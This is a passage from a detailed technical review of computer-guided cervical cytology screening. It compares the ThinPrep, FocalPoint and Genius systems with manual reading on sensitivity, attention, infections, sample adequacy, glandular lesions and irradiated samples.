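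Cells at the edge of a field also make the two kinds of error harder to tell apart. If the software centres a field on the object it ranked highly, an abnormal cell at the margin may be there by accident, beside a normal cell that was ranked higher. Counting such cases as location errors would reclassify about 8 of the 46, making the split roughly 38 to 17.

#### Losing sight of the rest of the slide

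The reviewers thought that restricting readers to a few fields also made difficult cells harder to judge. A reader who has gone over the whole slide knows how large and dark its ordinary nuclei are, and whether inflammation has changed the cells everywhere. A reader who sees only the machine's selection must compare each nucleus mostly with the largest and darkest on the slide, so an abnormal one may stand out less.

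This was an opinion rather than a measurement, and the rereading provides some evidence against it. The reviewers recognised abnormal cells on 46 of the 55 slides by looking at the fields, so the fields usually held enough information for an expert who already suspected an abnormality. The loss of context may still matter to a less senior reader working quickly.

A cell's surroundings can also mislead readers. *What Was I Thinking?*, an eye-tracking study of pathologists grading prostate cancer, recorded which nuclei they looked at and for how long, and concluded that the architecture of the surrounding tissue biased their grading of the nuclei. Cervical slides hold loose cells without that architecture, so the size of any such effect there is unknown. The newer Genius system, described in *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, removes still more context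 by displaying the selected cells in a gallery of tiles.

### Whether fewer fields sharpen attention

Before the ThinPrep Imaging System went into clinical trials, its developers expected field selection to improve readers' concentration. David Zahniser, then Cytyc's vice president of scientific affairs, told CLP Magazine that people who look at normal cells all day have well-documented problems with vigilance "because the mind wanders". He thought one could assume that readers would be more vigilant if the machine directed them to a limited number of suspicious fields.

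Five of the screeners in Manchester answered a survey after using both machines, and all five strongly agreed that guided reading was more monotonous than manual reading. Four disagreed that it was easier to concentrate with the machines, and the fifth was neutral. One wrote that both machines made the work more monotonous and led to tiredness and lack of concentration.

Five opinions are weak evidence, and a bored reader is not necessarily inaccurate. The trial did not test whether misses became more common towards the end of a session, which would suggest fading attention. Still, the survey is some evidence against the assumption that richer fields automatically hold a reader's interest. One reason they might not, which Zahniser also mentioned, is that most normal slides contain some cells the machine flags as abnormal. A reader therefore spends much of the day dismissing the machine's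 suggestions.

The timings do not clearly show that readers looked longer at each field in guided reading. By the observers' figures, guided reading of a ThinPrep slide took 76 seconds, or about 3.5 seconds for each of the 22 fields. Manual reading took 322 seconds, or about 2.7 seconds for each of 120 fields. But the guided average probably includes some full reviews. If one slide in ten needed a five-minute full review, that would leave about 46 seconds per slide for the 22 fields, or 2.1 seconds each.

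Physical discomfort may also discourage readers from marking doubtful cells. Marking one commits the reader to a full search of the slide, and four of the five screeners reported motion sickness during full searches on the ThinPrep microscope because the slide keeps moving. Guided first readers did call fewer slides low-grade than manual first readers, 5.3% against 7.5%. However, this reluctance should have affected ThinPrep more than FocalPoint, since none of the five preferred ThinPrep for full reviews, yet ThinPrep's relative sensitivity was, if anything, slightly higher.

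### When abnormal cells are rare

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, even if they are paying attention. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes this problem from classic vigilance experiments, where observers wait for a brief signal. A slide, by contrast, stays under the microscope until the reader moves on. The reader can miss an abnormal cell by moving on too soon, or by becoming reluctant to call anything abnormal after a long run of normal slides.

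An experiment tested this effect by showing photographs of cervical cells to cytologists in Boston and South Wales. In one condition half of the photographs were abnormal, and in the other only 2% or 5% were. The two groups saw different photographs, so their error rates are not comparable.

| | Abnormal cells missed when half the photographs were abnormal | Abnormal cells missed when few were abnormal |
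|---|---|---|
| Boston | 17% | 30% |
| South Wales | 27% | 42% |

This is the most relevant of the visual-search experiments because the participants were trained cytologists judging cervical cells, and it shows that expertise does not remove the effect. It does not show that guided reading makes the effect worse, because the participants looked at photographs rather than moving a slide under a microscope, and no machine had selected the images from a slide they were reading.

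Guided reading might reduce the effect, since the machine's fields should contain a higher share of abnormal cells than the whole slide, but the possible gain is limited. A machine that shows 22 of 120 fields can raise the share of abnormal fields by a factor of at most 120/22, or about 5.5. If 1 field in 200 is abnormal across all the slides in a laboratory, perfect selection would raise that to about 1 in 37, or 2.7%, which is still within the range of rare abnormalities in the experiment. Guided reading does not change the share of slides that are abnormal.

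The effect also matters for the Manchester rereading, because only about 1 in 20 of the slides the original readers saw was abnormal, while every slide in the review came from a woman with CIN2+. In the experiment, 36% to 43% of the misses disappeared when abnormal photographs became common. Some of the 46 cases may therefore have been recognisable mainly to someone who expected to find disease, so it would be unfair to attribute all of them to carelessness.

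Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 together. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in routine work than in the later session, where half the cases were positive. A cytology laboratory could copy the design by adding known abnormal slides to the daily stack, some for guided reading and some for manual, to test whether field selection changes the size of the effect.

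### How computer marks change a search

Most experiments on machine guidance come from radiology, where computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious places on an image. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, which reports experiments from 2023, distinguishes two stages at which a mark can do harm. During the search, a mark may draw a person's eye to one area, so that they examine others less thoroughly. During the decision, it may affect how they judge something already found. In one of the experiments, people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass when the computer had marked the wrong place, although the same laboratory had not always found this.

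The first kind of harm only partly applies to guided cytology, because a reader who stays within the fields cannot see the rest of the slide, whereas a radiologist can still see the unmarked parts of a mammogram. Within a field, though, a reader could focus on the cell that the machine seems to have picked and fail to examine a less obvious one near the edge. That would fit the reviewers' remarks about edges, but no cytology experiment has established that it happens.

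*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022) reported another set of experiments, which compared ways of presenting the marks. People missed fewer cancers overall when they searched the mammogram before seeing the marks than when the marks were there from the start, and false alarms did not increase. However, they missed 11% of correctly marked cancers when they searched first, compared with 6% when they saw the marks immediately.

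For cervical slides, this order would mean that a reader examines the whole slide manually and then looks at the fields the machine selected, much like the second checks that PAPNET performed in the 1990s. It might catch more disease, but laboratories would lose the time savings they bought the machines for.

Telling people how reliable the computer is has had mixed results. The 2023 experiments found that drawing attention to its mistakes helped people find cancers, while *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, from 2024, reached the opposite conclusion. The 2024 experiment also shows how far such work is from a cytology laboratory. People without medical training, rather than cytotechnologists, looked at 200 mammograms, 12 of which contained one of four cancers that the researchers had pasted in. The cancers were realistically rare,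 but each positive image held a single mass rather than abnormal cells scattered over several fields.

### What eye tracking could settle

MAVARIC's term "interpretation error" covers several failures. The reader may never have looked directly at the abnormal cell, may have glanced at it without noticing anything wrong, or may have studied it and decided it was normal. Overlapping fields might help with the first, and training in look-alike cells with the last. Researchers could distinguish these failures by using a camera to track the reader's gaze.

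There seems to be no published eye-tracking study of people reading machine-selected fields on cervical slides, but researchers have used eye tracking on related tasks. In *Eye Movements as an Index of Pathologist Visual Expertise*, pathologists viewed 10 digital breast slides while a camera recorded their gaze 60 times a second and software logged every zoom and movement. The same set-up would work for digital cervical slides, where the computer already has a record of the cells it selected.

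A British study of CT colonography, in which radiologists look for growths called polyps in scans of the bowel, combined eye tracking with computer marks. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reports that the marks drew the radiologists' eyes to polyps sooner, but that the radiologists also spent longer on each scan. This supports the idea that marks attract attention quickly, but it can't show what happens when guidance also shortens the examination, as it does in cytology.

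### A trial in which guidance helped

Recent evidence from China shows that directing a reader's attention need not lower sensitivity. ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance vs Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026) describes a randomised crossover trial with 1,920 women at four centres. Four cytopathologists read the same liquid-based slides with and without a deep-learning system in alternating sessions. Sensitivity was 85.7% with assistance and 71.3% without it. Specificity was similar, and assisted readings were much faster.

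A gain of 14 points would be surprising if guidance in itself made readers inattentive. The result could reflect better selection of cells, a better display, or the readers' experience. All four readers were non-experts who missed more than a quarter of the positive cases when working alone, so they had more room to improve than Manchester's screeners had with the older machines. A trial that gave experienced and inexperienced readers the same selected fields would show how much of the benefit depends on the reader's experience.

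## What the selected fields show poorly: infections, glandular lesions and inadequate samples

Besides looking for squamous precancer, readers of cervical slides note infections, check the glandular cells that line the cervical canal, and decide whether the sample contains enough cells for a result. Hologic includes all these tasks in the intended use of the ThinPrep Imaging System. But the machine chooses fields for their large, dark nuclei, which are little help in detecting a fungal infection or a shortage of cells. Such findings don't trigger a full review, so the reader usually judges them from the 22 fields alone.

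### Infections and benign changes

In the US trial, manual readers reported infections or other benign changes on 405 of 9,550 slides. Guided readers reported them on 293, or 28% fewer. Hologic breaks these figures down by finding, and some slides had more than one finding.

| Finding | Manual reading | Guided reading |
|---|---|---|
| *Trichomonas* | 8 | 8 |
| *Candida* (yeast) | 47 | 31 |
| Predominance of coccobacilli | 71 | 60 |
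| *Actinomyces*, herpes or other infection | 3 | 2 |
| Inflammation | 218 | 156 |
| Atrophy with inflammation | 68 | 46 |
| Other reactive changes | 34 | 14 |

*Trichomonas* matters most to the patient, because it is sexually transmitted and doctors treat it even when it causes no symptoms. Each method reported it eight times, though not necessarily on the same slides, and eight cases are too few to rule out a difference between the methods. *Candida* often lives harmlessly in the vagina, and doctors normally treat it only in women with symptoms. The same is broadly true of an excess of coccobacilli, which can be a sign of bacterial vaginosis. Most of the missing reports of these two would therefore not have changed the women's care. Inflammation and reactive changes need no treatment in themselves. A note of atrophy with inflammation might help explain an older woman's soreness, but she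 would often have told her doctor about the soreness already.

The trial's panel did not check any of these findings, so some of the additional manual reports may have been wrong. Hologic gives only totals, not the number of slides on which the two readings agreed. If the two readings agreed on at least a dozen of the *Candida* slides, which seems likely, chance probably does not explain the fall from 47 to 31.

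Seeing only selected fields could explain part of the pattern. Bacteria often cover much of a slide, whereas *Candida* may lie in only a few places. Reports of coccobacilli fell by 15%, compared with 34% for *Candida*. But reports of reactive changes also fell by about a third, even though these changes often enlarge the nucleus and so should show up well in the selected fields. Readers may have recorded fewer minor findings when they were working quickly through 22 fields. The guided reading always came second, so they may also have become less diligent about such details as the study went on.

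Patients and readers' recording habits vary widely between studies. When Hologic later compared the original machine with the compact one, readers using the original reported *Candida* in 1.6% of readings, about five times the rate for guided readings in the earlier trial. Total benign findings were similar for the two machines, but the study included no manual readings, so it does not show whether guided readers overlook infections.

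### Judging whether a sample has enough cells

If a slide has too few cells, the laboratory should report it as inadequate and the woman should have a repeat test. The 2001 Bethesda criteria set the minimum for a liquid-based slide at about 5,000 well-preserved squamous cells. This averages about 42 cells per field if they are spread over 120 fields.

Cytyc lets readers estimate the total number of cells from the average per field, counted in either the 22 selected fields or 10 fields along a diameter of the cell spot. The advantage of the diameter count is that the machine does not choose the fields. Suppose a slide has 4,200 cells, or 35 per field, and the selected fields are 25% more crowded than the rest because the software selected for cells. A reader using those fields would count about 44 cells per field, estimate a total of 5,250 and accept an inadequate slide.

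#### The US trial

Readers in the US trial estimated adequacy under the older 1991 criteria, without using either count. The panel then decided which slides were truly inadequate.

| | Manual reading | Guided reading |
|---|---|---|
| Slides called inadequate, out of 9,627 | 66 | 29 |
| Truly inadequate slides recognised, out of 58 | 17 (29.3%) | 8 (13.8%) |
| Adequate slides wrongly called inadequate | 49 | 21 |

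Guided readers called 37 fewer slides inadequate. The panel judged 28 of these adequate, so accepting them would have spared women a needless repeat test. The other 9 were inadequate, and accepting them gave false reassurance. Both methods accepted most of the truly inadequate slides.

However, the panel's judgement is a weak standard. In a follow-up study, Cytyc took the slides on which the two readings disagreed about adequacy and compared several methods of assessing adequacy with a control cell count. The 1991 methods did not agree with one another or with the control, so the company now recommends counting cells.

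Guided readers did much better in Hologic's later study, recognising 79% of inadequate slides with the original machine and 78% with the compact one. This suggests that how readers judged adequacy caused much of the problem in the first trial. But the later slides may have been easier, and the study again had no manual reading for comparison. The machine also stops some poor slides. In the study of 260 slides, 40% of the readings of inadequate slides on the original system were lost because the machine could not image the slide or the data were missing.

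#### Inadequate slides in MAVARIC

Kitchener and colleagues also found fewer inadequate results with guided reading, 1.8% against 2.8%. In a laboratory handling 80,000 slides a year, that would mean about 800 fewer repeat tests. But much of the difference appeared only at the final stage of checking.

| Slides called inadequate, out of 48,271 | Manual reading | Guided reading |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | 1,237 (2.56%) | 947 (1.96%) |
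| After rapid review | 1,377 (2.85%) | 1,171 (2.43%) |
| Final result | 1,366 (2.83%) | 879 (1.82%) |

After rapid review, 352 slides were inadequate on guided reading but negative on manual reading, and 581 were the reverse. In the final results, these numbers fell to 69 and 556. The checks removed four-fifths of the inadequate results found only on guided reading, but hardly any of those found only on manual reading. The final figures therefore exaggerate how much more readily guided readers accepted a slide.

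It is harder to tell whether the 556 women with a negative guided result and an inadequate manual one would have been better off without a repeat test. If CIN2+ was as common among them as in the rest of the trial, about eight had it. A negative result would have postponed those women's next test for three or five years, while an inadequate result would have brought them back much sooner. The other 548 or so would have avoided an unnecessary appointment. The trial's main comparison of sensitivity does not answer this question, because it excludes slides that were inadequate by either method.

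FocalPoint's No Further Review label adds another risk, because a slide with few cells of any kind may rank as low-risk. Of the 4,569 slides with this label, 110 (2.4%) were finally judged inadequate after both readings. Rapid review or a second run through the machine had identified only 45 of these. A laboratory that filed every slide with this label without human reading would have sent all 110 women a negative result.

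### Why glandular lesions are harder

Adenocarcinoma in situ is a precancer of the glandular cells that can develop into adenocarcinoma. The lesion may lie high in the cervical canal, where the sampling brush picks up few abnormal cells. These cells often reach the slide in crowded groups. Normal cells from the canal and the lining of the womb also form crowded groups, and their overlapping nuclei look dark. Software that ranks clusters by average darkness can therefore place a harmless group above an abnormal one.

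Readers also find these cells difficult to classify. The Bethesda category atypical glandular cells (AGC), called AGUS until 2001 (AAFP, *The 2001 Bethesda System Terminology*), covers cells whose nuclei look too abnormal for a reactive change but are not clearly malignant. The diagnosis has no numerical threshold (Terzioglu, Aragao and Barroeta, 2025, *“Atypical Glandular Cells” on Cervical Cytology*). In a Slovenian study of 573 smears (*ESP Abstracts 2013*), 85% of the slides first reported as AGC came from women whose follow-up found no neoplasia, and another 14% came from women with squamous disease.

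#### Glandular cells on the ThinPrep system

The US trial had only 10 slides that the panel classed as AGUS. Guided readers put four in the right category and called four negative, while manual readers put three in the right category and called two negative. A difference of two slides is too small to show which method is better.

Hologic's study of 260 slides shows more clearly how glandular and squamous abnormalities differ in the fields:

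| | AGUS slides | HSIL slides |
|---|---|---|
| No abnormal field, original machine | 36% | 2% |
| No abnormal field, compact machine | 44% | 3% |
| Median number of abnormal fields, out of 22 | 2 | 20 |

The percentages suggest that each machine had only about 30 readings of AGUS slides, probably of ten slides. But Hologic's larger comparison of the two machines, in which readers could go on to a full review and a pathologist also examined the slide, found a similar pattern. On the original machine, 47 of 117 readings of AGUS slides (40%) were negative and 7 were unsatisfactory. Only about 2% of readings of HSIL slides did not give an abnormal result. Guided readers therefore miss glandular changes much more often than high-grade squamous ones. Manual readers may too, and many AGUS slides come from women without serious disease.

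MAVARIC compared guided reading directly with manual reading, but it found only 22 cases of glandular precancer or cancer among the women whose slides were read both ways. Manual reading alone found four of them, and guided reading alone found one. If both methods found the other 17, the relative sensitivity of guided reading was 18/21, or 0.86. By the trial's formula, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.68 to 1.07, so the loss of sensitivity could be much larger than the 8% for all CIN2+, or there could be no loss.

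In *Accuracy of Thinprep Imaging System in detecting atypical glandular cells*, Jayamohan, Karabakhtsian and colleagues (2009) checked the selected fields on 39 slides reported as AGC or adenocarcinoma after guided screening. On seven slides (18%), including one adenocarcinoma, the most abnormal cells were outside the 22 fields. The true proportion could be from about 8% to 33%. It may be higher than 18% among all glandular lesions, because the study could include only slides that someone had recognised as abnormal. Even when the most abnormal cells were outside the fields, less abnormal cells within them could still have led the reader to review the whole slide.

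Jayamohan and colleagues suggest a full manual review when readers see possibly atypical or reactive cell groups, or groups of womb-lining cells in women aged 40 or over. This precaution may be less necessary for clear-cut cancers, because about a third of the 33 cancer slides in Cytyc's small study were glandular and the selected fields showed abnormal cells on all of them.

In the largest series, Quddus, Neves and colleagues (2009) compared the 11 months before a Rhode Island hospital introduced the ThinPrep Imaging System with the 11 months after.

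| | Before (manual) | After (guided) |
|---|---|---|
| Slides | 108,371 | 104,555 |
| Reported as AGUS | 158 | 126 |
| Biopsy or follow-up: adenocarcinoma in situ | 4 | 4 |
| Invasive cervical adenocarcinoma | 1 | 2 |
| Adenocarcinoma of the womb lining | 8 | 8 |
| LSIL | 12 | 18 |

The share of AGUS reports that led to an abnormal biopsy rose from 21% to 31%. Quddus and colleagues regard this as a real improvement, though it was not statistically significant by their own test. Most of the additional abnormal biopsies were LSIL, a squamous abnormality. The number of glandular precancers and cancers hardly changed, at 13 before and 14 after. That stability is reassuring, but with so few cases the true rate of detection could have halved or more than doubled. The figures also leave out women whose glandular disease the readers missed.

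Opinions at the time were more favourable than such small numbers justified. Austin (2010), in *Computer‐assisted Papanicolaou imaging*, called computer-assisted screening a valuable tool for finding glandular abnormalities. Friedlander, Rudomina and Lin, in *Effectiveness of the Thin Prep® Imaging System in the detection of adenocarcinoma*, were more cautious, describing the existing evidence as limited. But their own study found the system effective, according to Quddus and colleagues.

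#### Glandular cells on FocalPoint

Chute, Lim and Kong (2010) tested FocalPoint's ranking of slides, but not its choice of fields. They ran 66 SurePath slides with atypical glandular cells through the machine, along with 172 control slides on which readers had reported cells from the womb lining. Follow-up biopsies showed high-grade squamous disease, glandular precancer, cancer or a complex overgrowth of the womb lining in 38 of the 66 women.

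FocalPoint labelled none of those 38 slides No Further Review, though with so few slides the true rate could be as high as about 8%. It ranked 27 for review but put only nine of these (33%) in the highest-risk quintile. Random ranking would have put 20% there, and in the Vassilakos study 85% of HSIL slides were there. The other 11 slides presumably went to Process Review, the category for technical problems, and would have needed a manual reading.

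Placement in a low risk group is therefore poor evidence against glandular disease, and Chute and colleagues advise readers to check for it carefully whatever the ranking. If a reader overlooks a glandular lesion on a slide with a middling score, the American second check of the highest-scoring negatives may also miss it. In MAVARIC, one woman whose slide was labelled No Further Review turned out to have glandular precancer or cancer.

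### Atrophic and irradiated samples

After the menopause, the surface of the cervix thins and the sample may consist mainly of small, immature cells. Their nuclei look large for the size of the cell, and inflammation can make them look more abnormal. FocalPoint rejects some of these slides, which then get a manual reading. Kitchener and colleagues list no such rejections for the ThinPrep system, so its readers presumably judge most atrophic slides from the 22 fields. Harmless atrophic nuclei could fill those fields and hide a small-celled precancer that looks similar.

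There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. Only 17% of the women whose slides were read both ways in MAVARIC were aged 50 or over, and the main results do not separate them from younger women. In Hologic's comparison of the two machines, about 8% of the slides came from women past the menopause.

Pelvic radiotherapy causes similar problems. It can leave cells with bizarre shapes or several nuclei for years, and some of the changes mimic HPV infection. Doctors still use cytology after treatment to look for returning cancer. *Cervicovaginal cytology in patients undergoing pelvic radiotherapy using the Focalpoint system* (Stein, Fregnani and colleagues, 2015) examined 9,345 SurePath slides at a Brazilian cancer hospital, including 378 from women who had had pelvic radiotherapy. Cytotechnologists first read the slides manually in routine work. About a year later, the same group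 reread them with FocalPoint GS without seeing the earlier results.

| | Radiotherapy, manual | Radiotherapy, guided | No radiotherapy, manual | No radiotherapy, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides | 378 | 378 | 8,967 | 8,967 |
| Any abnormality | 51 (13.5%) | 62 (16.4%) | 378 (4.2%) | 443 (4.9%) |
| ASCUS | 6 | 13 | 72 | 89 |
| HSIL or worse | 17 | 20 | 116 | 99 |
| Abnormal slides with CIN2+ on biopsy | 16 | 20 | 131 | 126 |

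Stein and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two readings agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. For HSIL or worse, kappa was 0.57 in the irradiated group and 0.67 in the other women, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely. Working back from these values suggests that both readings called about 11 irradiated slides HSIL or worse, out of 26 that at least one reading placed in that category. For the other women, it was about 72 out of 143. Agreement on individual high-grade slides was therefore only moderate in both groups, and not clearly worse after radiotherapy.

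The biopsy counts give no sign that guided reading detected less disease than manual reading in irradiated women. It found four more cases, but that is too few to show that it detects more. In routine care, the manual result would have prompted most biopsies, which should have put guided reading at a disadvantage.

The two readings also differed because the cytotechnologists had no clinical information during the guided one, including whether the woman had had radiotherapy. A reader who knows about the treatment can expect strange-looking nuclei and discount some of them, so the additional ASCUS reports may be due to the missing history rather than the machine. The study tested only FocalPoint. The ThinPrep system tends to select large, dark nuclei, so it could fill its 22 fields with harmless irradiated cells, and a reader without the patient's history would have little to explain their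 appearance.

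## How results change with the display and the mix of patients

Readers give different results for the same slides on different equipment, even when both machines show them 22 fields. When Hologic compared its ThinPrep Imaging System with the compact version, the Integrated Imager, readers recognised 59.6% of slides with HSIL or worse on the older machine and 67.5% on the newer one. Results may also change when the machine shows individual cells instead of fields, or when a laboratory receives slides only from women who have tested positive for HPV.

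### The same number of fields on a newer microscope

Hologic ran the comparison at three US laboratories, with 2,514 slides whose diagnoses a panel had settled in an earlier study. About half the slides were abnormal. At each laboratory, three pairs, each made up of a cytotechnologist and a pathologist, read every slide on both machines, producing 7,542 readings per machine.

| Threshold | Sensitivity, older | Sensitivity, newer | Specificity, older | Specificity, newer |
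|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCUS+ | 86.0% | 89.8% | 89.8% | 87.9% |
| LSIL+ | 77.8% | 83.7% | 92.5% | 90.6% |
| ASC-H+ | 73.3% | 80.7% | 92.7% | 91.1% |
| HSIL+ | 59.6% | 67.5% | 95.1% | 94.0% |

The 7.9-point gain in HSIL+ is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 11.2), but most of it came from readers grading slides differently. Among 570 paired readings of HSIL slides, 93 rose to HSIL or worse on the newer machine and 36 fell below it. Only three of the 93 had been negative on the older machine. In the other 90, readers had already called the slide abnormal, either at a lower grade or as a glandular abnormality, so they should have searched the whole slide. They therefore had the chance to see the same cells on both machines and judged them differently.

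#### Did the newer machine choose better fields?

Hologic's fields-only study of 260 slides provides little evidence that the newer machine selects fields better. The median number of abnormal fields was the same on both machines for HSIL slides, and only one higher on the newer machine for LSIL and ASCUS slides. Readers classified HSIL slides as HSIL or worse slightly less often on the newer machine (71% against 77%), whereas in the main comparison they did so more often.

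#### Reading order and time

The readers used the newer machine first and the older one two weeks later. Any slides they remembered should have helped them on the older machine, but they may have become less careful the second time.

The median reader worked faster on the older machine, getting through 9.8 slides an hour compared with 6.6 on the newer one, or about 6.1 and 9.1 minutes per slide. Waiting for the newer machine to scan each slide took 1.5 minutes, which leaves about 7.6 minutes for everything else, still about 1.5 minutes more than on the older machine. Unfamiliar controls, more full reviews or closer attention to the cells could explain the remaining difference. Hologic did not track the type of review in this study, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

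#### A lower threshold

Sensitivity rose and specificity fell at every grade, as they would if readers had simply become quicker to call slides abnormal. A standard model from signal-detection theory gives an idea of how much this could explain. It assumes that a reader's impression of how abnormal a slide looks follows a bell curve for diseased slides and another, equally wide, for the rest. The reader calls every slide above some cut-off HSIL or worse. If the cut-off moves and nothing else changes, the new sensitivity is

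Φ(*z*(old sensitivity) + *z*(old specificity) − *z*(new specificity)),

where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into the proportion below it, and *z* does the reverse. With the figures for HSIL+, this is Φ(0.244 + 1.656 − 1.558) = Φ(0.342), or about 63.4%. A lower cut-off could therefore account for 3.8 of the 7.9 points. The same calculation for ASCUS+ accounts for 2.1 of the 3.8 points gained, again about half.

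A clearer view through the newer microscope might explain some of the rest, but the gain was uneven. Hologic had made one slide from each sample on an older slide processor and another on a newer one. HSIL+ sensitivity rose by 11.3 points on slides from the older processor and 4.0 points on slides from the newer one. A better microscope should have helped with both, although some of the difference could be chance.

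### Ranked cells instead of fields

Hologic's Genius system changes the display much more. According to the US regulator's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI algorithm* (2024), the system scans the whole slide and uses a neural network to pick out cells and clusters. The reader sees 30 of them in a gallery of five rows, grouped by type of abnormality, and can call up six more for each row. The first four rows give priority to abnormal cells, and the fifth is for infections.

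An image of the whole slide appears beside the gallery, and the reader can move around the image and zoom in anywhere. The reader must look at the entire gallery and, if the diagnosis is still uncertain, examine the glass slide under a microscope. Unlike with the 22 fields, seeing an abnormal cell does not automatically lead to a search of the whole slide.

#### Three readings of the same slides

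Hologic, which makes both systems and applied for the US clearance of Genius, submitted a study of 1,994 slides from four laboratories. Three pairs of readers at each laboratory read the slides manually, then with the ThinPrep fields and finally on Genius, with at least 14 days between readings. A panel set the correct diagnoses. The FDA gives the results for the 1,960 slides that the panel considered adequate, 709 of which (36%) it judged abnormal:

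| Threshold | Sensitivity: manual | ThinPrep fields | Genius | Specificity: manual | ThinPrep fields | Genius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCUS+ | 90.1% | 91.6% | 91.7% | 92.2% | 92.6% | 91.0% |
| LSIL+ | 84.7% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 91.7% |
| ASC-H+ | 79.6% | 84.3% | 87.8% | 97.0% | 96.4% | 94.2% |
| HSIL+ | 74.0% | 77.9% | 81.5% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 94.8% |

At the ASCUS+ threshold, readers identified abnormal slides in 1,950 of 2,127 readings on Genius and 1,948 with the ThinPrep fields, so ranked cells and access to the whole image hardly changed how many they found. These features did change the grades, as readers on Genius correctly called slides HSIL or worse in 31 more of 858 readings but wrongly did so in 87 more of 5,022.

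Readers' use of a lower cut-off for calling a slide HSIL+ could explain the whole gain in sensitivity. By the same calculation, lowering the cut-off until specificity fell from 96.6% to 94.8% would raise sensitivity from 77.9% to about 83%, slightly more than readers achieved on Genius. Starting from manual reading, the calculation gives about 82%. Under this model, all three methods were about equally good at separating HSIL+ slides from the others, and readers differed mainly in how readily they called a slide HSIL+.

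Genius also came last every time, so its readers had already seen each slide twice. Any memory of the slides would have favoured it.

#### One laboratory and two panels

The advantage of Genius over manual reading came almost entirely from one laboratory. At Site 3, readers recognised 54.4% of HSIL+ slides manually and 83.8% with Genius. That site contributed 60 of the 64 additional correct readings. At the other three sites combined, sensitivity was 80.1% with manual reading and 80.7% with Genius, and at one of them it was ten points lower with Genius. A new display seems to help most where the existing reading is weak, but the FDA summary does not break down the comparison with ThinPrep fields by site.

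The choice of panel also affected the results. Hologic's *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System Instructions for Use* (2023) appears to score the same readings against a different set of panel diagnoses. HSIL+ sensitivity was then 78.5% for Genius and 76.9% for the ThinPrep fields, which was not a statistically significant difference. In the FDA's version, the difference was 3.6 points and barely significant. For ASCUS+, sensitivity was about 76% against one panel and 92% against the other, with less than one point between the two displays.

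#### Which slides the two displays miss

The FDA summary does not report how many HSIL slides the ThinPrep readers called negative, but it does compare Genius with manual reading. With each method, 23 of 762 readings (3.0%) were negative. Only one pair of readings was negative by both methods, about as many as expected if the misses were unrelated. Most of these slides therefore had recognisable abnormal cells, and a second reading by the other method would have caught nearly all of the misses.

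The gallery may do better than the 22 fields on glandular abnormalities. In another study in the FDA summary, three cytotechnologists examined the galleries from repeated scans of 30 abnormal slides and found abnormal cells every time. Galleries from the five slides with atypical glandular cells had a median of 12 abnormal images, compared with two abnormal fields in Hologic's study of the ThinPrep system. But five slides are too few to establish an improvement, because a system that failed on 45% of such slides would still have a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding on all five.

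Giving infections their own row also led readers to report them more often. Readers reported infections or other changes in the vaginal flora in 17.6% of Genius readings, compared with 11.7% of readings with the ThinPrep fields and 12.3% of manual readings. No panel checked these findings, so some of the additional reports may have been wrong or of no importance to the patient.

### Genius and ThinPrep in a routine workload

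Abnormal slides were far more common in Hologic's studies than in routine screening. *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, from 2025, instead used 1,500 consecutive cases from a commercial laboratory in Dallas. Two of its eight authors worked for Hologic. Each of two pairs of readers reviewed 750 cases. One pair used the ThinPrep system first and the other used Genius first, which balanced the order of the systems better than the earlier study did.

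| | ThinPrep Imaging System | Genius |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with an abnormal original report | 66 of 87 (75.9%) | 74 of 87 (85.1%) |
| Agreed with a negative original report | 1,348 of 1,402 (96.1%) | 1,290 of 1,402 (92.0%) |
| Called ASCUS or worse | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| Average time per case, including pathologist | 138 seconds | 70 seconds |

The difference of eight abnormal slides could be due to chance, but the fall in agreement on negative slides was statistically significant. A lower cut-off for calling slides abnormal is again enough to explain the pattern. By the calculation, ThinPrep readers would have agreed with about 86% of the abnormal reports if they had called slides abnormal as readily as Genius readers did.

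However, the original reports are a poor standard for judging field selection. The laboratory normally used the ThinPrep system, so if its 22 fields had missed an abnormality, the report would probably have been negative. A Genius reader who found the missed cells would have been scored as wrong. Some of the extra abnormal results could therefore be correct, but only biopsies could show how many. The authors suggest another explanation, that the readers were still learning to use Genius.

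The sample had only four HSIL slides, too few to tell us much about serious disease. The paper cites a larger 2023 retrospective study by Ikenberg and colleagues, in which Genius was more sensitive than the ThinPrep system for ASC-H and for HSIL or worse.

### When only HPV-positive samples reach the microscope

In HPV-first screening, the laboratory tests each sample for the virus and makes a slide only if the result is positive. This removes most of the normal slides. *Cytology interpretation after a change to HPV testing in primary cervical screening* (Rebolj, Mathews and colleagues, 2022) reports on an English pilot in which six laboratories ran both systems side by side, screening 403,269 women with the HPV test first and 931,539 with cytology first.

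About 12% of the women in the HPV-first group tested positive, and around a third of the slides from those women were abnormal. In MAVARIC, where staff read a slide from every woman, about one in 18 was abnormal. The relative difference was larger for serious disease. About 19% of the HPV-positive women had CIN2+ by the end of follow-up, compared with about 1.5% of all women in MAVARIC.

#### What readers expect to find

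The reader now sees abnormal slides often and knows that every woman has the virus. Both should make the reader less likely to dismiss a doubtful cell, because people miss fewer targets when targets are common.

The pilot's results fit this expectation. HPV-first screening sent more women directly to colposcopy (4.0% against 3.6%), although it should have sent slightly fewer because it no longer picked up HPV-negative women with high-grade slides. After adjustment for age, laboratory and deprivation, the odds of direct referral were 16% higher. The odds of finding CIN2+ at these referrals rose by 17%, so the additional referrals found CIN2+ about as often as the others.

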